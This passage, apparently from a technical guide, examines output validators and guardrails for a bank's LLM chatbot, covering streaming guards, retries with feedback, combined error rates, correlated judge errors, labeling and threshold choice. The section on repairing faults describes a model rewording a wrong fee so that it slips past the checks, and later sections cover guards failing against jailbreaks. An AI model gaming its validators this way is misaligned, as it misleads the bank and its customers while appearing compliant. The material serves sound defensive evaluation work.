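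The operator can choose how many suspicious tokens the monitor must find before it stops a reply. Requiring more raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. These results may somewhat overstate the monitor's accuracy, because the test replies came from the same dataset as the training replies. The labels were also crude. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and software then labeled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful.

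Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* for checking at the end of each sentence. Their guard reads the user's question and the reply so far while the model writes the next sentence, and the user sees only text that has passed. In a simulation with 160-token replies divided into 16 chunks, each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to a reply, while running the checks during generation added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second.

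Checking during generation works only if each check takes less time than the model takes to write the next chunk. At 40 tokens a second, the model writes a 10-token chunk in a quarter of a second and the whole 160-token reply in 4 seconds. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured 0.83 seconds per check for Llama Guard 3, so 16 checks would take over 13 seconds. The bank would need a faster guard or larger chunks.

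Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. Much of this early detection came from training on partial replies. On one benchmark, WildGuardTest, the same model caught 61.3% within two sentences when trained only on complete replies, and 88.7% when partial replies were added. Some of the early detection may come from the user's request instead of the reply, because a guard that sees a dangerous request can flag the reply before it contains anything harmful.

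Yu and colleagues criticize token-level guards for frequent false positives, but their results only partly support this. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a token-level guard, flagged fewer safe replies than SentGuard on two of the five benchmarks. Its clearer weakness was later detection. On WildGuardTest, it caught only 52.8% of unsafe replies within two sentences.

Stopping an unsafe reply early also saves computation. SentGuard avoided generating between 64 and 451 tokens per unsafe reply, depending on the benchmark. A bank would save far less overall, since nearly all its replies are harmless and run to the end. Stopping a reply like the one to Maria Lopez, with the wrong fee in the first sentence, would save little.

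Even a better-trained guard has to judge a response before the model has finished writing it. *FreoStream*, another 2026 paper on streaming guards, reports that because of this missing context, guards often block sensitive but harmless text and become less reliable against jailbreaks. A second, slower check can undo some of the mistaken blocks. In *PGuard* (2026), a small detector scores every token using the model's internal state, and the system can send flagged text to a separate guard that reasons about it. The bank cannot read that state in a rented model, but it could run a fast classifier on each sentence and hold back only the flagged ones for an LLM judge. The judge would release some harmless sentences, but harmful sentences that the classifier had passed would never reach it.

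## Asking the model to try again

A reask lets the model rewrite text that code could not easily repair, such as a rude sentence, but the model can also restate the same error in words that the validator misses.

### What a reask prompt contains

Guardrails AI builds the prompt from the error messages of the validators that failed. If GoldFee and Competitor Check both call for a reask on Maria Lopez's reply, the request could look like this:

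```text
Your previous reply was:
"Hello Maria Lopez, the Gold account costs £4 a month, cheaper than
Northbank's. Call us on 020 7946 0018."
It failed these checks:
- The Gold account costs £6 a month, not £4.
- The reply names a competitor: Northbank.
Write the reply again without these errors.
```

Developers who want different wording can supply their own `reask_messages`. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes a retry loop that keeps the whole conversation and, after each failure, adds one message with the exact rejected response and another with the feedback.

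Mistakes in an error message reach the model too. In an example from Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, a model outputs "damn you!" and the error message also includes an instruction to remove a swear word that isn't in the output.

For structured output, the `full_schema_reask` setting determines whether the model rewrites the whole record or only the fields that failed. By default, Guardrails AI asks for the whole record if the developer declared it as a Pydantic model, and only the failed fields otherwise. Rewriting only the fee field saves tokens but, like the filter action, leaves "£4 a month" in the message beside it. A full reask gives the model a chance to make the fee and the message agree, but it may also change fields that already passed.

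### Retry limits and the cost of an attempt

In Guardrails AI, a single number, `num_reasks`, limits the retries in a guard call. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) offers finer control by adding two kinds of check to DSPy, a Python framework for building programs out of model calls. Both retry a failed call with the rejected output and an error message in the prompt. When the retries run out, `Assert` stops the program with an error, while `Suggest` logs a warning and continues. The bank might use `Assert` for a wrong fee and `Suggest` for a clumsy phrase.

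*Simulate to Generalize* sets separate retry limits for format and content failures, so a missing bracket doesn't use up an attempt meant for a harder content failure. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends stopping early if the model repeats itself.

Each attempt repeats both the model call and the validation. Suppose the bank's reask contains the original prompt of 600 tokens, the rejected reply of 30 and error messages of 20. The model reads 650 tokens and writes about 30. If the model takes 1 second and the validators take 2, a customer whose first reply fails waits 6 seconds instead of 3. If 8.8% of first replies fail, the average wait rises only to about 3.3 seconds, which greatly understates the delay for those customers. The bank can calculate the cost of its reasks from the token counts in Guardrails AI's history.

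### What blind retries can achieve

A blind retry sends the original prompt again without mentioning the failure. It can succeed only if the model's output varies. *Hybrid AI Patterns* warns that at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable token, the same input produces the same reply.

Suppose a share b of replies is bad, and the validator misses a share m of the bad ones and rejects a share a of the good ones. The bad replies that pass are then bm of the total, and the good replies that pass are (1 − b)(1 − a). Dividing the first by the sum of both gives

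bad share among released replies = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − a))

With b = 0.10, m = 0.30 and a = 0.02, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.882), or 3.3%. If the retries are independent and every request is equally hard, the same ratio applies to each attempt, so the number of retries doesn't change it. The bank would need labeled replies to estimate a and m.

Retries raise the share of requests that get an answer. The validator rejects b(1 − m) + (1 − b)a of the replies, or 8.8%, so the share answered with up to n retries is 1 − 0.088ⁿ⁺¹. Over 10,000 requests, allowing one retry adds about 776 good replies and 26 bad ones.

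Some requests are harder than others, so the last two columns of this table cover a case where one request in ten gets a bad reply 82% of the time and the rest get one 2% of the time, which still averages 10%.

| Retries allowed | Answered, equal difficulty | Bad share, equal difficulty | Answered, mixed difficulty | Bad share, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.2% | 3.3% | 91.2% | 3.3% |
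| 1 | 99.2% | 3.3% | 96.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 3.3% | 98.9% | 5.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 3.3% | 100% | 6.4% |

With mixed difficulty, the bad share nearly doubles, because most of the retries go to the hard requests.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked it with a more thorough set. Programs for easy tasks passed within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder tasks, where faulty programs were more likely to pass the limited tests. If a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computation were free.

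*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same limit for systems that generate several answers and submit one that a checker accepts. For any one task, the chance of submitting a correct answer levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct. Difficulty can also vary widely between tasks. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 math problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The estimate based on each problem's own success rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

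### Repairing the fault or rewording it

Feedback changes how likely the second attempt is to succeed. If this works, the model copies the fee from GoldFee's message and writes, "Hello Maria Lopez, the Gold account costs £6 a month. Call us on 020 7946 0018." This is better than the fix that replaced only the amount, because it also removes the comparison with Northbank.

In the bad case, the model writes that the account costs "four pounds a month, less than at the bank across the road". This reply is as wrong as the first, but it passes both checks because GoldFee finds no pound sign and Competitor Check finds no listed name. The model need not have intended this, since rewording is one way to produce text that passes. Repeated feedback can therefore push the reply toward whatever the validator accepts, even if the bank would reject it.

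A reask can also produce an answer that passes validation but is useless. In Guardrails AI's example of the made-up person, the model's second attempt gives the name as `<PERSON>` and the email address as `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`.

In the earlier example, the validator passes 9,120 of 10,000 first replies, including 300 bad ones, and rejects 880. If feedback led to a good reply in all 880 cases, the bad share would be 300/10,000, or 3.0%. Feedback could not lower it further, because the validator never triggers a reask for the 300 bad replies it passes. If all the second attempts passed but more than about 29 were still bad, the bad share would exceed the 3.3% expected from blind retries. Successful feedback would help more with mixed difficulty, where unlimited blind retries would lead to a bad share of 6.4%.

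*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) reports a small test with 15 programming tasks. One model's first program passed the visible test on every task, so the loop never asked it for a repair, even though one of those programs failed the hidden tests.

An error message that includes the correct fee, as GoldFee's does, is less likely to make the model write "four pounds" than the message "remove £4". The bank can also keep one check outside the retry loop. After the guard has finished, the application could have an LLM judge compare the final reply with the tariff sheet, and send a standard answer if the reply fails. The model never receives the judge's objections, so it cannot reword the reply to satisfy them.

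### Evidence on feedback

In 2023, Singhvi and colleagues tested their checks with gpt-3.5-turbo on four tasks, using 500 test questions. The table compares the results of a single attempt with those of a program that could retry with feedback.

| Task | Rule that the program checked | Outputs that met it | Wider measure of quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | Short, distinct search queries | 66.2% to 88.0% | Correct answers | 41.6% to 43.0% |
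| Long answers | Citations faithful to the source | 78.8% to 90.8% | Contains the answer | 60.2% to 60.4% |
| Quizzes | Valid JSON | 37.6% to 98.8% | Valid quiz question | 30.5% to 70.5% |
| Tweets | No hashtags | 19.8% to 67.6% | Overall quality | 30.5% to 30.6% |

Compliance with the rules rose much more than the broader measures did, except for quizzes. The share of tweets faithful to their source fell from 79.0% to 70.4%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the rules for tweets conflicted, so that fixing one fault undid the fix for another. For quizzes, adding worked examples to the prompt produced valid JSON every time without retries.

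These results don't show how much of the gain came from the messages, because only one side had extra attempts. The same problem affects much of the earlier work on self-correction. Yuvraj Verma notes in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) that the gains reported for Reflexion and Self-Refine, two 2023 methods in which a model criticizes its own work, were relative to a single attempt. In 2024, Olausson and colleagues found that such repair was often no better than drawing more independent samples, and Huang and colleagues found that self-correction did not reliably improve reasoning without an outside signal, which a validator's message can supply.

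Yuvraj Verma directly compared blind retries with retries that included feedback, using small models and 378 programming tasks. After up to eight retries, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the tasks with blind retries and 68.8% with the failed program and its test results in the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 82.0% and 81.0%, too close to show which method was better. Real test results did not help measurably more than only being told that the program was wrong. Models that received their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for blind retries. About half of the possible gain came in the first two retries.

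Ray and Goyal found a large benefit from feedback in text-based games, where a validator rejected impossible commands. Each model had four calls per game and played 50 games with each kind of message:

| Message after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error | 28% of games won | 16% |
| The position and the rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, with a list of valid commands | 72% | 58% |

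Nearly all of the improvement came from the valid alternatives. Writing the same information as prose instead of JSON made almost no difference. In a smaller set of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight did not help the models that received only the original error.

Other reports conflict on whether telling the model about its error helps. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a phone word game in which a message such as "word has 7 letters but we asked for 5" worked better than retrying without feedback. The app also had to list the rejected words, because the model often suggested them again. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), retrying without feedback worked better on search tasks, since models often repeated an invalid query after being shown the error.

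*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measures the value of feedback by having models rewrite a faulty response with and without it. On 1,000 samples of naturalistic data, a large model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% with feedback and 26% without it. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a second model that had the correct answers wrote the feedback, but the models solving the problems still leveled off below the accuracy they should have reached. Most of their remaining errors came from not following the feedback rather than from faults in it.

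These results favor feedback when the message contains a correction the model can use, as GoldFee's does. If a validator returns only "failed", a blind retry may work just as well and uses fewer tokens.

### Format errors and factual errors

Retries suit format errors because code can check a format completely. A parser rejects malformed JSON however the model rewords it. If m is 0, the formula gives a bad share of 0 for format errors.

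In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) asked nine models for structured data and returned the validation error after each failure, with up to three retries per step. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on all 475 first attempts because it wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences. It eventually produced valid output in 451 of those cases, but needed an average of 9.36 attempts to complete a three-step run.

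The two models that added code marks produced 681 failed outputs, and 327 of these would have been valid without a retry if the application had stripped the marks. Most of the others also had a field that was too long, but the first error message reported only the parsing failure. In all 24 cases where Haiku ran out of retries, a field was still too long, and in 23 of them the model had received the length error only once. The application should therefore strip the marks first, as Guardrails AI's parser does, and then report every fault it finds. Amit Verma proposes this but did not test whether it reduces retries.

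Factual errors are harder to correct by asking the model to try again. If a grounding validator reports only that the tariff sheet doesn't support "£4", the model may try £5 next, and a validator that misses 30% of wrong fees may pass it. If the message includes the right fee, the bank's code already has the answer and could write the sentence without the model. A reask is more useful when the model has to fit the fact into a longer explanation.

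Sometimes a reply fails a check because the user's question was unclear. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes a service that checks replies against rules in formal logic. For most failures, the model uses the findings to rewrite the reply, and the service checks it again. If the findings show an ambiguity, the application asks the user to clarify. If Maria Lopez had asked only what "the account" costs, asking which account she meant would be better than having the model guess again.

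### The growth of defensive prompts

A team that keeps seeing the same failure will probably add a warning to the main prompt. tianpan.co's *The Validator Trap* argues that such warnings accumulate until nobody can explain why they are there, and that they distract the model from its task. The article is a practitioner's opinion and gives no data for its claim that prompts grow by 5% to 10% a month. But the bank's prompt could easily grow this way, starting with an instruction to answer questions about accounts and then gaining separate warnings about pound signs, Northbank, placeholders and sarcasm.

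Warnings may also only partly work. When Amit Verma gave Haiku a more forceful instruction about format, 33.9% of its attempts had code marks, compared with 49.0% under the original prompt. The two sets of questions were not matched, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

A reask adds the correction only to requests that need it. With the 680-token reasks and 8.8% rejection rate from the earlier example, reasks add an average of 60 tokens per request. A single 20-token warning in the prompt would add fewer if it prevented every failure, but ten such warnings would add 200 tokens to every request. Reasks also cause delays, so a simple remedy for a common failure still belongs in the prompt.

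tianpan.co recommends recording which failure led to each warning, then removing the warnings one at a time and rerunning the tests to find out which ones still matter. The bank should repeat this when it changes models, because a new model may no longer make the mistake. It should also count first-attempt failures in these tests, since a reask can repair the reply and hide the effect of removing a warning.

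## Error rates of a chain and how to measure them

A common argument for adding validators is that a bad reply has to get past all of them to reach the customer, so each extra one makes the application safer. The argument has three premises:

- Each validator catches faults that the others miss.
- The validators' errors are independent.
- The extra false positives are tolerable.

### Validators that look for different faults

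Suppose staff at the bank collect 1,000 bad replies, of which 500 quote a wrong fee and 500 disclose another customer's data. The grounding check misses 20% of the wrong fees, and Detect PII misses 40% of the leaks. Together they miss 300 replies, 100 with wrong fees and 200 with leaks, because each validator checks for only one of the faults. Multiplying the two rates would wrongly give 8%, or 80 missed replies. Detect PII might also block a reply with a wrong fee because it contains the bank's phone number, but it would stop doing so once the bank corrected that false alarm.

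Validators' miss rates multiply only when the validators check for the same fault and their errors are independent. Adding a validator for a different fault is still useful, but it doesn't lower the miss rate for faults the chain already checks for.

Some validators add nothing, because others already catch the same replies. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes checks automatically from the history of a developer's prompt. If the developer once added "Don't reference race in your answer", the system turns that instruction into a candidate check. The paper reports tests on nine applications, with about 75 labeled examples each. In one that wrote emails to new software customers, a single check caught every bad email in the sample, so a set of 12 checks could do no better. The other checks might still catch faults that the sample didn't contain, so SPADE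 also has a mode that keeps each one unless a selected check already covers the same failures.

### Validators that miss the same replies

If two validators look for the same fault and have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share of bad replies that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if the validators tend to miss the same replies. The result can never exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. With two validators that each miss 30%, the chain misses 9% if the errors are independent and 30% if both always miss the same replies.

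Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study pairs of language models judging the same claims. They tested 15 models on five datasets and compared the models' written answers with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers, compared with 9.1% according to the probes. The rate was lower for the probes because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

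Developers often choose a judge from a different supplier to avoid shared errors. With one kind of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

The formula shows why changing families helps so little. For two validators that each miss 30%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint misses from 16.6% to 14.5%. Lowering each miss rate to 25% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces joint misses to 13.0%. The bank should therefore compare specific pairs of judges on its own replies rather than assume that two brands are safer than one.

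Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found shared errors on a larger scale. On a multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did accurate models from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

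Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. A judge at the bank could make the same mistake about a general fact, such as how long a transfer takes. It is less likely to accept a wrong fee if the tariff sheet is in its prompt.

Larger panels have the same weakness. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If each model had got 70% of the questions wrong, independently of the others, the expected number missed by all 37 would be about 0.02. Some of the 160 may be very hard or have a wrong answer key, but a bank's chain will also encounter hard cases. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much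 independent information as two.

Validators that work differently can still share a cause of error. For example, if GoldFee and a provenance judge both receive last year's tariff sheet, both will pass last year's fee.

### How false positives add up

If any validator can block a reply, the chain rejects a good reply whenever at least one of them makes a mistake. For independent validators with false positive rates a₁ to aₙ, the chain's rate is

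1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

If five validators each reject 2% of good replies, and their errors are independent, the chain rejects 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of good replies. Twenty such validators would reject 33%. Without independence, the rate for five can range from 2%, if they all reject the same replies, to 10%, if no two reject the same one. To keep a chain of five independent validators at 2% overall, each would need a rate of about 0.4%.

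Overlap between checks reduces a chain's false positives, but it can also mean that a second check adds little protection. Two toxicity checks that both react to the word "idiot" will reject the same harmless apology, so the bank loses only one good reply. They will probably also pass the same polite but cruel remark.

The results for SPADE show how quickly the errors can accumulate. Shankar and colleagues first kept every candidate check that wrongly rejected at most 25% of good outputs by itself. They then ran the remaining checks together:

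| Application | Checks | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit suggestions, all checks under the limit | 67 | 88% | 97% |
| Outfit suggestions, SPADE's selection | 40 | 22% | 62% |
| Lecture summaries, all checks under the limit | 32 | 53% | 100% |
| Lecture summaries, SPADE's selection | 24 | 19% | 100% |

A chain can reject most good outputs even if each check rarely does. If 67 independent checks each rejected only 3% of good outputs, together they would reject 87%. In SPADE's test on lecture summaries, removing eight checks cut false positives by more than half without letting through any more of the bad outputs in the sample. For outfit suggestions, the same approach let through more than a third of the bad outputs. SPADE chose the checks and measured them on the same few examples, so the checks would probably do worse on new outputs.

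Whether a false positive rate is tolerable depends on how much harm the validator prevents. Suppose the bank sends 100,000 replies a month, 100 of them bad, and adds a fifth independent validator with a 2% false positive rate to a chain of four. The chain's false positive rate rises from 7.8% to 9.6%, so it blocks about 1,840 more good replies. If the new validator catches two bad replies that the others miss, it is worth adding only if a miss does over 900 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true when the missed reply leaks an account number, but not when it mentions Northbank.

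### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often bad replies occur. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is bad, and a validator has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 replies:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good replies | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are correct, a precision of 4.3%. On a test set in which half of the replies were bad, the same validator would have a precision of 98%. It would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% to reach even 50% precision on the bank's traffic.

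If the bank replaces its model with one that makes half as many errors, the validator's precision falls to 2.2%, although the validator hasn't changed. Staff who review the alarms may then stop reading them carefully.

### Tests on real incidents and on attacks

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, tested whether moderation systems would have stopped chatbot failures that actually happened. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 conversations with reliable evidence of what the chatbot had written. For each one they also produced a safe version, in which they corrected the chatbot's replies but kept the user's messages. They then ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose models on both sets. The table shows some of the results:

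| System | Real incidents flagged, of 68 | Safe versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain's LLM-based evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 (12%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-4o with a list of hazards | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

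The paper reports a false positive rate of 40% for LLM Guard, but that figure is the share of its alarms that were false (35 of 87). The percentages above are instead shares of the 68 safe conversations.

LLM Guard, from Protect AI, is the closest to a chain of validators because it combines several models and hand-written rules. It caught more incidents than any other dedicated system but also flagged half of the safe conversations, as would be expected when false positives add up across checks. Ordinary customers would trigger fewer false alarms, because even the safe conversations included provocative questions.

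More than a third of the incidents involved false information, which a moderation system cannot recognize without a source to check it against. GPT-4o did much better, partly because its prompt described hazard categories that the researchers derived from the same incidents. The test was also lenient toward systems that read one message at a time. If a system flagged the user's message in a real incident, that counted as a detection, but the researchers didn't check the user messages in the safe versions for false alarms. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

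Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that any guardrail that lets less harm through must block more useful text, reduce its quality or take longer. They tested commercial services, small classifiers and LLM judges on five sets of attacks and five sets of mostly ordinary or harmless prompts. This table averages the F1 scores within each group:

| Guardrail | F1 on attacks | F1 on harmless prompts | Seconds per check |
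|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o with a short prompt | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written reasoning | 0.92 | 0.93 | 8.2 |

Azure and Bedrock fit the trade-off argument, since each is strong on the kind of prompt where the other is weak. Guardrails AI does not, because Enkrypt AI's product beat it on both kinds of prompt and was faster. A developer can therefore sometimes improve on all three measures by switching products, and the trade-off applies only among the best ones. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, so a bank should repeat the comparison before relying on that ranking.

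Guardrails AI had one of its lowest scores, 0.62, on harmless prompts that the researchers selected from its own jailbreak dataset. These prompts resemble attacks, so they are a harder test than ordinary questions about fees. None of these results measures how well a validator finds a wrong fee.

### Labeling real traffic

To learn its own error rates, the bank needs people to read replies and decide which are bad. With one bad reply in 1,000, reading a random sample is inefficient, so it is better to sample flagged and passed replies separately.

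In the example with 2,088 alarms, staff might read 300 flagged replies and find 13 bad ones. This gives a precision of 4.3% and suggests that the validator caught about 90 bad replies. Recall is much harder to estimate. If staff also read 2,000 of the 97,912 passed replies, they will probably find no misses, since only ten of the passed replies are bad. But finding none is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 0.15% among passed replies, or about 147 misses. Recall could be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

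The bank can narrow this range by reading a larger share of the replies that are likely to be bad, such as those that scored just below the threshold or that a slower judge flagged. It then has to weight the results. If staff read one in 10 of these replies and one in 100 of the rest, each miss they find in the first group counts as 10 and each in the second as 100.

Staff can also plant faults in good replies, for example by changing £6 to £4, and count how many the validator catches. This takes little work, but it measures recall only on errors that somebody thought of. Artificial errors can also be much easier to detect than real ones, as they were in Sinha's tests of hallucination detectors.

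Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for errors that two judges share, which needs no labels. A developer asks both judges about a pair of opposite claims, such as "Gold costs more than Silver" and "Gold costs no more than Silver". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both judges accept both claims, they share an error. For written answers, with a correction for the judges' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors. It cannot detect the rest, in which both judges consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

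Privacy rules may forbid staff from reading customers' conversations. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, had a second model estimate whether a guard's decisions were correct, using labeled examples only from other datasets. They tested three guard models on 13 datasets, most of which contained attacks. The guards missed 46% to 59% of bad inputs on average and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of good ones.

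Granite Guardian, the weakest guard, made the correct decision 58% of the time. GPT-5.4, given ten labeled examples, correctly judged whether Granite Guardian was right 84% of the time. For another guard, Qwen3Guard, the same method was more accurate than assuming every decision was correct on only six of the 13 datasets. GPT-5.4 also read the input, so much of the gain may come from its being a better guard. The bank could use such estimates to look for problems, but it would still need labels.

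### Criteria drift

Labels are only useful if the people who assign them know what counts as bad. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen to help developers work this out. It operates in five steps:

1. A language model suggests criteria based on the developer's prompt, and the developer edits them.
2. The model writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either in code or as a prompt for an LLM judge.
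3. Meanwhile, the developer grades sample outputs as good or bad.
4. EvalGen compares each version with the grades and selects the one that agrees best.
5. A report shows how many bad outputs the selected checks catch and how many good ones they reject.

The researchers asked nine developers to use EvalGen on an application that extracted well-known people and organizations from tweets. The developers changed their minds about the criteria because of the grading, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided after reading more outputs that it was enough if most of the names were. One admitted to giving a bad grade just for consistency with earlier grades.

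Developers also interpreted the same criterion differently. For a criterion against hashtags, EvalGen wrote code that searched for the # character. This suited a developer who wanted "Nike" instead of "#Nike", but not another who wanted the tool to leave out Nike if it appeared only as a hashtag. The nine developers gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the checks matched their grades.

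The bank would probably have the same experience with its rule about competitors. Staff might start by failing every comparison with Northbank, then decide after reading 50 replies that a correct price comparison is acceptable if the customer asked for one. They would then need to regrade the earlier replies, because otherwise a validator that followed the new rule would seem to make mistakes. It is better for two people to grade some of the same replies and discuss their disagreements before anyone calculates recall.

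Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, which generates its criteria without human help:

| Application | Tool | Checks | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summaries, 84 outputs | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical summaries, 84 outputs | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Product descriptions, 100 outputs | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions, 100 outputs | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |

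EvalGen needed only 16 graded outputs per application, while SPADE used all the graded outputs. For product descriptions, four checks chosen by people caught more bad descriptions than nine checks chosen by a model. But those four checks also rejected 39% of good descriptions, which is too many for most live applications. The medical checks missed two-thirds of the bad summaries.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

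Once the bank has labels, it can choose a threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. With b for the share of bad replies, m for the miss rate and a for the false positive rate, as in the formula for retries, the average cost per reply is

b × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − b) × a × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a higher score means a more suspicious reply, and a false alarm costs the bank £1 because some customers phone after receiving a standard answer. For 100,000 replies with 100 bad ones, the totals might be:

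| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs £50 | If it costs £200 | If it costs £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 7,992 | £8,242 | £8,992 | **£17,992** |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,998 | £2,498 | **£3,998** | £21,998 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 200 | **£1,700** | £6,200 | £60,200 |

The best threshold differs in each case, although the validator is the same. A mention of Northbank might belong in the £50 column and a leaked account number in the £2,000 column. The bank will have to estimate these costs, but even a rough estimate is better than a default chosen by someone who doesn't know its business.

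A shortcut exists if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 30% of replies with a score of 0.3 are really bad. The validator should then fail a reply when the score exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

With costs of £1 and £200, the threshold is about 0.005. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors cost the same. Many classifiers' scores are not calibrated for the bank's traffic, especially if bad examples were much more common in the training data, so it is safer to choose the threshold by comparing actual error counts. The bank should also measure the error rates on replies that it didn't use to choose the threshold, because the chosen value will partly fit chance patterns in the first sample.

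### Testing the whole chain

Testing each validator separately does not show how much their errors overlap or how their fixes affect one another. The bank should therefore run labeled replies through the whole chain, with the same validator order and failure actions as in production. People should then grade the final text, because a fix can spoil a good reply without blocking it.

A second run with every validator set to noop shows which validators reject each original reply. The bank can then count, for each validator, the bad replies that only it catches and the good replies that only it rejects. A validator with no unique catches and many unique false alarms is a candidate for removal, unless it guards against a rare, serious problem that the sample may not include.

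The bank should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt, a validator or the tariff sheet. A new model might write fees in words, for example, which GoldFee misses. Shankar and colleagues note that such changes can also alter the criteria, since people develop them in response to the outputs they see. An old set of labeled replies is still useful for comparing versions of a validator, but the bank needs fresh replies to measure how often the new model makes each kind of mistake. Suppliers can also update a hosted model without the developer noticing, so it is sensible to test a small sample every month.

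### A certified limit on missed attacks

A miss rate measured on a sample may be lower than the true rate by luck. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, published a method in November 2026 that allows for this. The developer sets the highest acceptable share of missed attacks, and the method looks for a judge prompt that stays below it while passing as many harmless texts as possible. The simpler version, CPS, works like this:

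1. A language model writes 20 candidate prompts for the judge, using one part of the labeled data.
2. The judge runs with each prompt on a second part, which the first step did not use.
3. For each prompt, a statistical formula called the Clopper–Pearson bound converts the number of missed attacks into an upper limit on the true miss rate. The limit is stricter than for a single prompt, because one of 20 could look good by chance.
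4. CPS discards every prompt whose limit is above the acceptable share.
5. Of the rest, it selects the prompt that passes the most harmless texts. If none is left, it returns nothing.

With the researchers' settings, the selected prompt has at most a 10% chance of breaking the limit. A second version, CRISP, rewrites the prompts over several rounds based on their results. It reveals only limited information about the second part of the data, so the prompts can't simply adapt to those examples.

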